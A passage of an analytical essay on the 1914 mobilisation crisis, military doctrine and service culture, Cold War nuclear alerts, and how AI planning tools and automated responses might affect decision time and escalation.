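Trachtenberg's argument that leaders kept control is the stronger one. Herwig, drawing on a volume by eleven scholars that he co-edited, reports that small groups of leaders, perhaps five to ten people in each capital, decided on war. The tsar changed his mind twice in two days. But a leader can control each decision and still have too little time to make it well, or know too little about what it will set off. Bethmann's late discovery of Liège is an example. The National Interest's *The Great War* calls Tuchman's interpretation mistaken but of considerable value in the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy had read her book, which had left him worried about war by miscalculation.

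### What planning software could have shortened

A government that wants to do something its plans do not cover must wait while its staff writes a new plan, and then while the force moves its people, fuel and munitions. AI planning tools mostly affect the time spent writing the plan. The right-hand column below is an estimate, assuming the staff already had accurate data on reservists, wagons and track.

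| Task in 1914 | What set the pace | Could software have shortened it? |
|---|---|---|
| Write a timetable for a German deployment in the east | Months of staff work | Yes, probably to days or less |
| Write a Russian schedule for mobilising only against Austria-Hungary | Staff work that nobody had done | Yes |
| Get new orders to depots, stations and commanders | Printing, couriers, telegraph | Partly; it needs modern networks too |
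| Bring reservists to their depots and equip them | Distance, roads, horses | Hardly |
| Carry the armies to the frontier | Track, trains, loading ramps | A little, by finding idle lines |
| Take Liège | Forts and heavy guns | No |

Russia would probably have gained the most. According to Trachtenberg, the partial mobilisation was working as a warning because it made Bethmann put pressure on Vienna. If Yanushkevich's staff could have shown that a partial mobilisation would not disrupt a later general one, the tsar would have had a reason to wait a few days before ordering it. That might not have been enough to prevent war, because the earlier preparations had already alarmed the German generals, and the Russian generals expected to fight Germany and wanted to be ready.

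The software would have helped Germany less. If Moltke had had an eastern timetable on 1 August, he could not have told Wilhelm that the change was impossible. But he would still have needed about two weeks to carry it out, while France mobilised behind him.

A faster plan also would not have closed the gap between the 40 days Russia needed to mobilise and Germany's 14, which was the main reason Germany hurried. Better use of the railways might have narrowed it somewhat. If Russia had cut its time to 30 days, Germany would have had 16 days to defeat France instead of 26. German generals might then have dropped their plan as hopeless, or they might have insisted on mobilising even sooner. The second reaction is at least as likely, because many of them already wanted to fight before Russia finished rearming in 1917.

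How much time software can save today depends on the operation. Most of the 72-hour American air tasking cycle is spent on planning, and the flight takes only hours, so better tools could remove most of the delay. An armoured division, however, has to load tanks, fuel and ammunition onto ships and trains. If planning takes three days and the move three weeks, a tool that plans in an hour saves about an eighth of the total time.

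### Trials of AI-assisted planning staffs

The US Army has already built software to draft courses of action. The Army Research Laboratory's COA-GPT was tested in Project Convergence, an experiment at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. Leaders draw on a shared map to show the software what they intend, and it generates options for them to compare. DVIDS's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* says the aim is to cut planning time "from days or hours to seconds". This is the laboratory's own claim, and the article gives no measurements to support it. Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise* reports that the exercise involved nearly 10,000 troops from five countries and more than 90 technologies, so its overall success or failure would be weak evidence about one planning tool.

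*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026), published by the US Army War College, describes a game held on 18 July 2025 in a course for officers on theatre army staffs. Theatre armies are the headquarters that run Army operations across a whole region. The game was set in the Pacific, and one team had Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers at first discouraged the team from using it because of problems in earlier trials. As soon as they allowed it, the officers asked Donovan for a solution.

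Donovan's plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The officers realised this about thirty minutes into play, but one of them still defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the team nearly lost the game because it was slow to change course. They call this anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

In an exercise on 1 July 2025, Army strategists in their basic course had to propose a US policy after a Chinese cyber-attack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the first recommendation from Donovan, an AI system, so they at least did not anchor on its level of aggression. But neither the officers nor Donovan's output mentioned Taiwan, which the lead facilitator considered an important omission.

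Wilcox and Metcalf conclude from the model's failure to mention Taiwan that such models can't reach an explanation that nothing in their data suggests. One exercise is too little evidence for that conclusion. The scenario didn't mention Taiwan, and the students missed it too, although they are capable of reaching such explanations. The facilitator noticed the gap because he had watched earlier classes, and a staff could have asked the model which regional issues it had left out.

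The authors call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential". Without a comparison of many teams with and without the tool, nobody can tell how often such anchoring happens, or whether a confident colonel with a bad first idea would have had the same effect. GPT-4o is also several generations old. Newer models may well detect a fuel shortage, but people also find it easier to trust a better plan without checking it.

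Wilcox and Metcalf report that, in an earlier trial with theatre army staff officers, language models could not reliably calculate, reason about geography or retain information over long stretches of work. A movement plan, such as a railway timetable, needs all three. A sensible headquarters would therefore use the language model to interpret what the commander wants and ordinary scheduling software to work out the routes and quantities.

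In October 2026 the US III Armored Corps tested AI tools in a planning exercise with British and Polish partners. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* (2026) mentions the exercise but doesn't describe its design or give numbers or results. It notes only that the Army's announcement of 20 October reported no case of AI carrying exercise material into real operations. In April the US I Corps had run its own exercise, in which units from Alaska to Australia simulated a battle across the South China Sea. In the Army release published by EIN Presswire as *LANPAC 2026* (2026), generals stress speed of decision but say nothing measurable about the plans. The two exercises show that large headquarters are practising with these tools, but not whether they plan better with them.

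### More options, or less time to stop?

Supporters of AI planning expect it to give leaders more options. The events of 1914 partly support this, since the tsar and the Kaiser each asked for an option that no staff had worked out. But leaders can use an option only if the fuel and trains are available and the units know their parts. Donovan's plan failed for this reason, and for a while it left the team with fewer options than before, because the officers stopped looking for others.

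Wilcox and Metcalf advise planners to think a problem through before giving it to the machine. That is good advice, but their case suggests it is not enough, since the team had to start without Donovan and still anchored on Donovan's plan. It would probably help more to require several plans at once, each with its transport and supply needs written out, and to have someone outside the team check those figures.

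Critics worry instead that faster planning shortens the time in which leaders can stop. Wilcox and Metcalf open with a fictional example in which software drafts strike orders unasked, fills an officer's screen with them, and gives her 60 seconds to approve. In 1914, though, the staffs had finished their plans before the crisis, so a machine that planned faster would not have shortened the time leaders had.

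The Cuban missile crisis is a better example of this worry. More of Kennedy's advisers came to support the blockade only after several days of argument and staff work. If software had given Kennedy a finished strike plan on the first afternoon, he would have had to accept or reject it before his advisers had developed the case for a blockade. A leader can guard against this by setting a time for the decision and keeping to it even if the plan is ready early.

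After leaders order an attack, the time they have to stop it depends on the kind of force they are using. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July 1914, but its army could not invade in strength until about 12 August. This gave diplomats two weeks to propose a halt, and no planning tool would have shortened that delay. A missile launch leaves no such delay, even if it took a long time to plan.

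Software could even make a mobilisation easier to stop. Leaders' orders to halt in 1914 mostly worked. The Russian staff was able to hold back the general mobilisation on 29 July because its telegrams had not yet gone out, and most of the German troops bound for Luxembourg stopped on 1 August. The generals feared what would follow a halt, with half the army on trains and no schedule for starting again. A tool that could quickly produce such a schedule would make a pause less dangerous and so easier to order. None of the published accounts of these trials reports a test of this. A simple test would be to halt a movement halfway through an exercise and time how long the staff takes to produce a workable plan for the units already on the road.

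## Doctrine and service culture as sources of escalatory choices

The general staffs of 1914 could offer their governments few options, partly because they had all prepared to attack. According to Van Evera, every European power adopted an offensive doctrine between 1892 and 1913, although machine guns, barbed wire and railways were making defence easier. Politicians and the public came to share this faith in attack, but armed forces also have their own reasons to favour it.

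### Why armed forces often prefer to attack

An army can go for decades without a serious test of its methods. Its officers expect war to bring confusion, bad information and sudden losses, and they want a plan the force can carry out despite them. Attacking helps because the attacker chooses the time and place and can, at least for a while, follow its own rehearsed steps, while the defender has to react. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Military Organizations, the Business of War, and what it means for Innovation* describe this as imposing your plan on an adversary who wants to do the same to you.

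According to the same notes, officers have an unusually strong interest in the size, wealth and independence of their service because a combat officer has only one possible employer, whereas a doctor can find other patients or move abroad. An army that promises a short, decisive war has a good case for a large budget. A detailed plan of attack also leaves politicians less to decide once the fighting starts, and officers can refuse to discuss the plan with them on grounds of secrecy. During the Cold War, the US Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, worked hard to keep its war plan from politicians and Pentagon officials.

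Snyder (1984), in *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive, 1914 and 1984*, argued that this preference does most harm when relations between a government and its army break down. A reader's detailed 2021 notes on the article summarise how he thought this happened in three countries.

Nobody outside the German army checked its plans. In 1890 Helmuth von Moltke the elder proposed dividing the army equally between east and west and staying on the defensive. After Schlieffen became chief of staff in 1891, the staff refused to consider this. Schlieffen's own war games showed that the French could defeat his attack by moving troops along their railways. In 1912, after Austria-Hungary complained about the lack of help against Russia, the staff tested a full attack in the east in a war game, and the French overran the German defenders in Alsace-Lorraine. But the organisers had added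 Belgian and Dutch troops to the attackers and made the German defence unrealistically weak. In games from around 1900, even a small German force had held its ground there. Snyder's *The Ideology of the Offensive* covers Germany in the chapter "Germany: The 'Necessary' Is Possible".

The French army favored an offensive doctrine because it wanted to win a domestic quarrel over military service. After the Dreyfus affair, in which the army wrongly convicted a Jewish officer of treason, a distrustful government cut service to two years and demanded a larger role for reservists. Both sides accepted that only long-serving, disciplined troops could attack, so an offensive doctrine was an argument for longer service. In 1911 General Joseph Joffre and his allies used such a doctrine to oust the army's commander, who had a defensive plan. Joffre replaced him and got three-year service restored in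 1913.

In Russia, one general wanted to attack Germany and another Austria-Hungary. Both had powerful friends, and no civilian could choose between the two plans. Russia therefore planned both attacks, with too few troops for either.

These three cases differ but ended the same way, which suggests that something besides domestic politics was at work. Snyder's article gives one possible explanation, that staffs read and copied each other's doctrine. The case for defence was also less obvious then than it seems now, because Japan had beaten entrenched Russian troops in 1904–05 by attacking them, though it lost a great many soldiers.

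### From doctrine to an incentive to strike early

Some of the reasoning behind the doctrine was bad. Ferdinand Foch, later the Allied supreme commander, claimed that faster-firing weapons favoured the attacker. He argued that if 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders, and at ten shots a minute they fire 10,000 more. But the ratio is still two to one, and the calculation leaves out that attackers have to cross open ground while defenders shoot from cover.

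Van Evera explains how such a belief gives governments a reason to strike early:

1. Officers believe that attack wins, so even a small advantage in numbers seems enough to take a lot of territory.
2. An army that mobilises a few days early has such an advantage until the other side catches up.
3. If the army can hide its first preparations, it has a realistic chance of getting that lead.
4. The other government can work all this out too. Each side therefore has a reason to move before it knows whether the other has moved.

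Suppose two countries can each call up 100,000 men a day, and one starts two days earlier. After ten days it has a million men and its rival has 800,000, a ratio of 1.25 to 1. That lead is useless if an attacker needs three to one to break through, but generals who believe 1.25 to 1 is enough will think it could decide the war.

Leaders in 1914 talked as if days mattered. Joffre warned the French cabinet that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. Van Evera calculates that a government could have gained at most two to four days, because its rivals noticed most secret measures within 18 hours and took a day or two to respond. That is close to the one to three days that leaders thought significant.

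Snyder doubted that any army expected a two-day lead to win the war, since they all assembled their troops well back from the frontier to guard against surprise attack. Erich von Falkenhayn, the Prussian war minister, was content for Germany to mobilise two or three days after Russia. Van Evera himself concludes only that the war was pre-emptive "in some modest measure", which seems about right.

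The doctrine had a stronger effect over years than over days. Russia planned to enlarge its peacetime army by 40 per cent, which was much more frightening to people who thought attackers usually win. According to the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, Moltke proposed in May 1914 that Germany provoke a war soon, while it could still win. Jagow recalled this after the war, when he had reason to blame the army.

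Doctrine may also explain why Russia's mobilisation timetables included no partial mobilisation for the tsar to order. Van Evera suspects that Russian officers never planned one because they considered it dangerous and did not want civilians to be able to order it. He admits that he inferred this from their other opinions.

### When governments overrule their armed forces

A government can force a different doctrine on its armed forces. Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) compared France, Britain and Germany between the world wars and found that, overall, the threats these countries faced explained their doctrines better than the services' own preferences did. In Britain, for example, the Royal Air Force (RAF) preferred bombers, but in the late 1930s ministers who feared German air attack gave priority to fighters, which won the Battle of Britain in 1940.

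Germany also felt threatened before 1914, yet its civilian leaders left the army alone. Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow deferred to Schlieffen as soon as he learned of the plan to march through Belgium. Snyder expected politicians who think war is near to listen more to their generals, the opposite of what Posen found. Both can be right, because a threat gives ministers a reason to look into doctrine, but they also need enough knowledge and confidence to argue with the experts. The British ministers had that knowledge and confidence, but even they added fighters without changing what the bomber crews believed.

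### Submarines, bombers and gas in the Second World War

If all armed forces preferred to escalate, they should have done so with every weapon they had. Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, examines a puzzle that doesn't fit this. Between the wars, governments condemned three kinds of warfare as inhumane: submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of civilians, and poison gas. In 1939 Britain and Germany both wanted to keep all three within limits. The limits on submarines broke down within weeks and those on bombing within a year, but neither country used gas against the other at all. Accidents happened with all three, and Legro wanted to know why only some of them led to escalation. He compares four explanations:

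- **Friction.** The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz held that chance, fear and bad information disrupt every operation. Accidental escalation should be most likely where fighting is complex and intense.
- **The security dilemma.** Steps that make one side safer make the other less safe. Escalation should follow where striking first brings a large advantage.
- **Traditional organisation theory.** Similar services behave alike and prefer to attack, so they should escalate with any weapon for which they have routines.
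- **Service culture.** A service should escalate with weapons that suit its idea of the right way to fight. It should play down incidents that involve the others.

On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, the German submarine U-30 sank the British passenger liner Athenia, killing 112 people. Hitler had ordered restraint, and the submarine command had repeated the order that day. The captain, Lemp, claimed he had mistaken the liner for an armed cruiser. Legro attributes the mistake largely to training. Karl Dönitz, who commanded the submarines, taught his crews never to miss an opportunity and built their doctrine around attacks on trade. They had so little practice in sparing protected ships that they needed written instructions on the eve of war. Hitler and the head of the navy were sure no German submarine had sunk the liner, but Dönitz thought one of his captains might have.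 By October, Germany had largely dropped its restrictions on submarine warfare against Britain.

The Royal Navy regarded submarines as a weapon for weaker powers and trained its submarine crews to scout and to attack warships. A week after the Athenia sank, a British crew also made a deadly mistake when the submarine Triton torpedoed another British submarine, the Oxley, but this was the kind of target British crews had trained to attack. In December, the British submarine Salmon found the German liner Bremen 2,000 yards away. It surfaced and ordered the liner to stop, as the rules required, and a German aircraft chased the submarine off.

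With bombing, the two countries reversed roles. British aircraft bombed Mönchengladbach in May 1940, perhaps by accident at first and then with official approval. Germany did not retaliate. Hitler reportedly assumed that someone had acted rashly, and the German air force, which saw its main job as supporting the army, was busy in France. On the night of 24 August, twelve German bombers overshot their targets and hit London, killing four people. The next day Winston Churchill, the prime minister, called for retaliation, and about 100 bombers set out for Berlin.

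Some evidence suggests that Churchill knew the raid was an accident. But his choice also depended on the options the RAF could give him. Hugh Trenchard, its chief for most of the 1920s, had claimed that bombing did twenty times as much damage to morale as to buildings, and he kept only officers who agreed with him. Churchill had long doubted this claim, but in 1940 Britain was better prepared to bomb Germany than to attack it in any other way.

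Neither the British nor the German army wanted to use gas in the Second World War. British officers remembered civilian chemists interfering in the First World War, and German officers thought gas would slow their fast attacks. When Polish troops used mustard gas to defend a bridge in September 1939, the German command assumed that no senior officer had ordered it. General Franz Halder stopped the foreign ministry from using the incident as propaganda. In December 1943 a German air raid on the Italian port of Bari hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard bombs. About 1,000 civilians died in the town, many of them from the gas, and the Allies tried to cover it up.

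Service culture also produced restraint, sometimes despite serious provocation, and moral scruples had little to do with it. In 1944, RAF leaders decided against using poison gas because it would have taken space in their aircraft from explosives and firebombs, which they trusted more.

Legro sums up the cases by asking whether each explanation predicted an accident or an unintended escalation:

| Case | Friction | Security dilemma | Traditional organisation theory | Service culture | What happened |
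|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, submarines: Oxley | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Britain, submarines: Bremen | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Germany, submarines | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Britain, bombing | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Germany, bombing | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Britain, gas | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Germany, gas | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Culture correctly predicts the outcome in all seven cases, and traditional organisation theory does so in three. Friction and the security dilemma are each correct in two of the six cases where they give a clear prediction. These scores are weaker evidence than they look because Legro assigned them himself. In his text, for example, friction makes escalation equally likely in all the submarine encounters, but in his table it predicts no accident in two of them. He also concedes that friction is difficult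 to disprove. All seven cases come from two countries in one war, which further limits the evidence.

### Does culture only reflect circumstances?

The main objection is that each service's beliefs may have reflected its country's strategic position. Britain depended on sea trade, so its navy had good reason to dislike attacks on merchant ships. Germany had long land borders, so it made sense for its air force to support the army.

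Legro chose his cases partly to deal with this. They all come from the same war, so differences in what was at stake can't explain why limits held for one weapon and not for another. He also looks for moments when circumstances favored one choice and culture favored another. Until the late 1930s the Royal Navy's most likely enemy was Japan, an island country that depended on shipping. Britain could not afford the battleships to fight Japan in the Pacific, yet its navy never seriously considered a blockade with cheaper submarines. In 1942 the British army ignored Japanese gas attacks in China, which was prudent because India was vulnerable to gas. By 1944 India was safe, but the British chiefs of staff still refused to accept the evidence of Japanese gas use.

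Britain's reasons for bombing Berlin are harder to settle. Churchill may have attacked the city to draw German bombers away from the RAF's airfields. Legro replies that there is little direct evidence for this and that the fighter force was not in serious trouble until about two weeks after the attack. But with France defeated, Britain had few other ways to hit Germany, and almost any prime minister would have been tempted to bomb it.

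The submarine comparison is the strongest of Legro's three, because British and German captains faced similar choices under similar rules and acted differently. The gas comparison is the weakest, because both countries could retaliate in kind and fear of retaliation would explain much of the same restraint. Legro's own documents show that British staffs worried about retaliation.

Circumstances probably shaped each culture, though Legro mostly leaves that question aside. But a culture can outlast the circumstances that produced it. Trenchard's officers were still running the RAF in 1940, when they had to fight a very different war from the one he had imagined.

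### Doctrine inside planning software

An AI planning tool can absorb a doctrine from the manuals it searches, from old plans and exercises in its training data, from its operators' written instructions, or from the way it scores options. If it ranks plans by speed and enemy losses, a plan to hold a position and wait will usually come near the bottom, even if nobody meant to favour attack. A model trained on the German war game of 1912 would have rated defence in the west as hopeless, and its users could not easily have known that the organisers had rigged the game.

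This is an argument from how such software works, not a finding about a tool in service. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) similarly argue that AI systems can contain political and ethical choices that commanders cannot see. They call this "delegated infopolitik". Manuals contain such choices too, but an officer can read a manual and disagree with a particular paragraph. Finding the equivalent in a trained model is much harder.

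They also warn of "algorithmic monoculture", in which many headquarters use similar AI and lose the variety of thought that helps people notice deception or surprise. Suppose three staffs each have a one in ten chance of missing a deception. If they work independently, there is a one in a thousand chance (0.1³) that all three miss it. If they all accept the same model's answer, and the model also has a one in ten chance of missing it, that chance rises to one in ten.

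Maven's spread is good evidence that staffs share software, but the claim that this has made them think alike is still unproven. One platform can run several different models. Human staffs were also never fully independent. The RAF spread one idea throughout the service with a staff college and selective promotion, and the armies of 1914 copied each other across borders. Shared software would make staffs' tendency to think alike worse, and how much worse depends on how often officers overrule the software.

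Software could also make doctrine much quicker to change. Trenchard needed years to build the RAF's culture, while an operator can rewrite a model's instructions in an afternoon. That might help civilian control, because a minister who could never change a general staff's habits could ask to read the instructions and have a sentence about restraint added. But an official could remove that sentence just as easily, and officers might not notice for months.

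New instructions may also have less effect than intended. The U-boat crews of 1939 had clear orders to spare passenger ships, but those orders came after years of training in aggressive attack. This evidence is about people, but a language model may have a similar problem if its instructions conflict with patterns in its training data. Researchers can check for this by testing the model's choices in simulated crises.

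A planning tool could instead show a staff the options its culture ignores. It has no career to protect and no favourite weapon, although its data may come from people who have both. If the Royal Navy had asked for ten ways to fight Japan in 1935, the tool might well have suggested a submarine blockade. That is conjecture, and in the Army strategists' exercise the model overlooked Taiwan, as the officers did.

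The history also suggests that knowing about an option is often not enough. The German staff knew of the elder Moltke's defensive plan and the discouraging results of Schlieffen's war games, but carried on as before. To matter, a neglected option has to reach someone who can overrule the service, as British ministers did on fighters. An AI tool that shows its options only to the planning staff will therefore change less than one that also shows them to the minister.

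An AI tool that draws attention to what a service culture overlooks could also weaken that culture's restraint. In the summer of 1941, German commanders received five reports of Soviet gas attacks, and twelve of their soldiers had mustard gas wounds. The commanders judged the evidence too weak and did nothing. Legro attributes this largely to their not wanting a gas war. A tool that matched the field reports with the medical records might have rated an attack as probable and listed retaliation as an option. The commanders could still have refused to retaliate, but they would have had to explain why.

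## Alerts and standing orders when two forces react to each other

German commanders could let the gas reports pass in 1941 because no standing order triggered retaliation. A force on alert has many standing orders that trigger action, and so does its opponent. As in the invented crisis at sea, one side's preset steps can look to the other like preparation for war. If the other side's procedures then call for higher readiness too, the first side's intelligence officers can truthfully report that the enemy is preparing.

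Scott Sagan's *Nuclear Alerts and Crisis Management* (1985) is the standard study of how American leaders have handled such alerts. The American scale, DEFCON, runs from 5 in normal times to 1 for war. In May 1960 Thomas Gates, the US defence secretary, asked for a quiet increase in command readiness while he was in Paris for a summit that was about to collapse. The Joint Chiefs of Staff turned his request into a worldwide DEFCON 3 alert, which soon became public.

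### October 1962 and October 1973

American forces went to DEFCON 3 as Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba on 22 October 1962. Two days later the Strategic Air Command went to DEFCON 2. It kept about an eighth of its B-52 bombers in the air and spread 183 smaller B-47s over 33 airfields, some of them civilian. Kennedy wanted the Soviets to notice the alert. But it also had effects that few people in Washington were thinking about, such as ground crews in Alaska loading F-102 fighters with nuclear air-to-air missiles.

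On 27 October a U-2 pilot, Charles Maultsby, flew towards the North Pole to collect air samples from Soviet nuclear tests, a routine flight that nobody had thought to cancel. He lost his way and strayed over eastern Siberia. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American F-102s took off from Alaska to bring him home. The two groups never met. If they had, the American pilots could have fired a nuclear missile without anyone's permission, because the aircraft had no lock to prevent it. Khrushchev complained to Kennedy the next day that Moscow could have taken the U-2 for a bomber.

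That same day American destroyers found B-59, a Soviet submarine with one nuclear torpedo, low batteries and no contact with Moscow. The US Navy used small practice charges to signal submarines to surface. Washington had sent Moscow a description of these signals, but the crews at sea apparently never received it. Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, later said the captain thought war might have begun and ordered his crew to ready the torpedo. According to Orlov, Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on the boat, helped calm the captain. In other accounts, the most dangerous moment came after B-59 surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it and fired nearby. Historians still dispute how close the captain came to firing.

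Also on 27 October, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down another U-2 without asking Moscow, killing its pilot. Kennedy and his advisers had agreed days earlier to answer such an attack by bombing the missile site responsible, but Kennedy decided to wait.

In October 1973 a ceasefire between Egypt and Israel broke down. On the night of the 24th Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to President Nixon that he might act alone to enforce it. Soviet airborne divisions were already on alert. Henry Kissinger and a few other officials, meeting without Nixon, put American forces on DEFCON 3, alerted an airborne division and recalled B-52s from Guam. They hoped the Soviet leaders would notice without the public finding out, but the news was out by morning. Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who attended the leadership's meetings, recalled that some of those present wanted to mobilise in response.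 Brezhnev chose to ignore the alert. The next day the UN Security Council agreed on a peacekeeping force without American or Soviet troops.

These crises stayed short of war mainly because someone held back the next response, as Kennedy did over the U-2 and Brezhnev did in 1973. As far as Western intelligence could tell, the Soviet Union also did not match the American alert with its own nuclear forces in 1962. It had far fewer weapons that could reach the United States, so it had good reason not to compete in readiness. Two equal forces might behave differently. The leaders also had hours or days between moves, but the crews of the F-102s and B-59 did not.

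Luck clearly mattered too, though it is hard to say how much. A near miss can show that the safeguards work or that they nearly failed. A Hudson Institute paper on nuclear decision time uses Sagan's phrase for this problem, "the catch 22 of close calls." On 27 October 1962, Kennedy's control over retaliation worked, but nobody had designed a safeguard for a lost pilot and fighters with nuclear missiles.

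An alert may also fail to produce any useful reaction from an opponent. *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, by Sagan and Suri, describes how Nixon secretly put American forces on nuclear alert in October 1969. He wanted Moscow and Hanoi to believe that he would do whatever was necessary to end the Vietnam War, but the war went on for years.

### When conventional operations threaten nuclear forces

*Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Posen, 1982) examined operations that, unlike alerts, are not meant as signals but could still threaten nuclear forces. Its case was NATO's northern flank, Norway and the seas around it. The Soviet Northern Fleet was based on the nearby Kola Peninsula, and a large share of Soviet missile submarines sailed from there.

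Suppose a conventional war had broken out in Europe. NATO would have needed convoys from America, and Soviet attack submarines would have tried to sink them. A navy trained to take the offensive would have gone north to find those submarines near their bases. But a crew that hears a submarine often can't tell whether it is an attack boat or one that carries nuclear missiles. To protect its ships, NATO would also have wanted to bomb airfields and radars on the Kola Peninsula that helped protect the missile submarines. Soviet leaders could have seen all this as the first stage of a nuclear attack, and would have had to consider whether to use their remaining missiles while they still could.

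Posen's *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992) argues that this kind of pressure naturally accompanies conventional war and is not a mindless accident. The argument is untested because the war never happened. The Soviet Union would have had reasons to wait, since it would probably have lost its submarines one by one over weeks and would still have had missiles on land. *Pathways to Disaster* (2023), a study from the Dutch research institute Clingendael, applies similar reasoning to Russia's war in Ukraine. It adds that Russia's command and intelligence systems are deteriorating and under attack, and that Russia mixes conventional and nuclear systems.

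Planning software could cause this problem even without an aggressive doctrine. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) reports an example from Stephen Herzog, a specialist in nuclear arms control. In it, the United States tries to hit a Chinese target with a conventional long-range missile, and the launch fails. A battle management system then picks the next best shooter, a submarine just off the Chinese coast. The submarine is a sensible choice by time and distance, but it leaves China seconds instead of minutes to work out whether the missile is nuclear. An officer could make the same choice, but software would make it sooner, and its scoring would not account for the enemy's warning time unless somebody had added it.

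### Postures that leave little time or pass authority down

Some arrangements made before a crisis shorten the time leaders have to decide during one. One example is launch under attack, which means firing land-based missiles after sensors detect an incoming strike but before it lands. The positions of the silos are fixed and known, so an attacker can target them. A missile from Russia needs about half an hour to reach them, which may leave the US president ten minutes or less to decide.

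The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) notes that submarines at sea don't create this pressure to launch quickly, because an enemy can't easily destroy them. It wants the United States to take its land-based missiles off high alert and remove rapid launch from its plans. Supporters of rapid launch reply that an enemy has less reason to attack if it can't be sure of catching the missiles in their silos. They also fear that two countries with their missiles off alert would race to restore them in a crisis. The Union's proposal addresses that risk, at least on the American side, because US plans would no longer call for putting the missiles back on alert. But a frightened government might not keep to those plans.

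Launch under attack is most dangerous when forces are already on alert. Barrett quotes the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair as saying that NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command, gave equal weight to satellites, ground radar and strategic intelligence. Positive signs from any two were enough for high confidence that an attack was under way. In a bad enough crisis, strategic intelligence was already positive, so one false alarm from a satellite or radar could have been enough to produce that confidence.

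Advance delegation gives officers lower in the chain of command the right to fire. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower authorized certain commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack made it impossible to reach him. An enemy then could not prevent retaliation by killing the president, but more people could start a nuclear exchange, and they would be deciding with bad communications. Officers may also be able to fire without authority. The captain of B-59 was supposed to have Moscow's permission to fire his nuclear torpedo, but he could fire it without a code from Moscow.

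The Soviet Perimeter system, which entered service in the mid-1980s, combines delegation with automation. According to former Soviet officers, it worked roughly like this:

1. The leadership switches the system on in a crisis.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and the system checks whether it still has contact with the General Staff.
3. If it finds explosions and no contact, authority to launch passes to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
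4. If they decide to launch, rockets carrying radio transmitters fly over the country and send firing orders to the missiles that remain.

On this account, people still make the last decision in Perimeter, although Western writers often call it a "dead hand" that fires by itself. The system could also have had a calming effect, because a leader who trusts it to retaliate even if he dies doesn't need to launch on an uncertain warning. Hermann, writing in the 1980s, reports that specialists generally agreed both superpowers would be safer if they were confident their command systems could survive an attack. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the former US officials discuss why Russia might need an automated chain of command and the United States does not.

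*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that automation could make nuclear threats more effective, just as a driver in a game of chicken can make the other driver swerve by throwing the steering wheel out of the window. In a 2019 paper that Keating describes, Horowitz imagined Kennedy programming his blockade to fire on any Soviet ship that tried to cross it. This might have persuaded Khrushchev, but it would also have removed Kennedy's chance to wait, which he used on 27 October. Such a threat also works only if the other side knows about it, and the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret for years.

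### A small model of action and reaction

This model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Two sides take turns, and each response is *r* times as large as the move before it, so the *n*th response is *rⁿ* times the size of the first move. "Size" could be the number of units a side puts on alert. A leader on either side reviews the situation after 24 hours.

| Time per response | Responses in a day | Latest response if *r* = 1.2 | Latest response if *r* = 0.8 |
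|---|---|---|---|
| Six hours | 4 | 2.1 times the first move | 0.41 times |
| One hour | 24 | 79.5 times | 0.005 times |

If each response takes six hours, a leader who checks once a day finds the crisis about twice as large as the day before and can still do something about it. If each response takes one hour, the crisis is about eighty times as large, because the two sides have had twenty more turns, even though neither has become more aggressive. At that pace, the leader would have to check every four hours to see only a twofold rise.

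If each response is smaller than the last, the exchange dies out at either speed, and sooner at the faster one. So speed is dangerous only when responses grow. The two sides can also respond by different factors. If one side's responses are 1.5 times as large as the move they answer and the other's are 0.6 times as large, each full round is 0.9 times the size of the one before, and the crisis fades. This is roughly what happened in 1973, when Brezhnev barely responded.

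Real crises differ from the model in several ways. No force can increase its response eightyfold for long, because it runs out of ships, missiles or alert levels. Responses also differ in kind, and sinking one crewed ship may matter more than putting a hundred on alert. In the model, a response's speed and size are independent, but a hurried staff may reach for the largest option it has rehearsed, while a fast and accurate system may be able to manage with a smaller response. Leaders also don't have to wait for a fixed review if their staff know which events to report to them immediately.

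### Automated responses already in use

For most defences against missiles, the factor is probably below one. An Aegis ship in automatic mode fires at whatever is flying towards it, and has nothing more to fire at once the missile is destroyed. Some armoured vehicles have a similar defence against anti-tank rockets. Fukuda, in a 2020 essay for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Tokyo, considers the risk from such systems fairly low as long as a person can step in. The exception is when a system misidentifies its target. Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft during the Iraq war in 2003, and the same error against a neutral or an opponent at a tense time could start an exchange of fire. The risk also grows if the automated response hits more than the incoming weapon, for instance when a battery fires back at the launcher and kills its crew.

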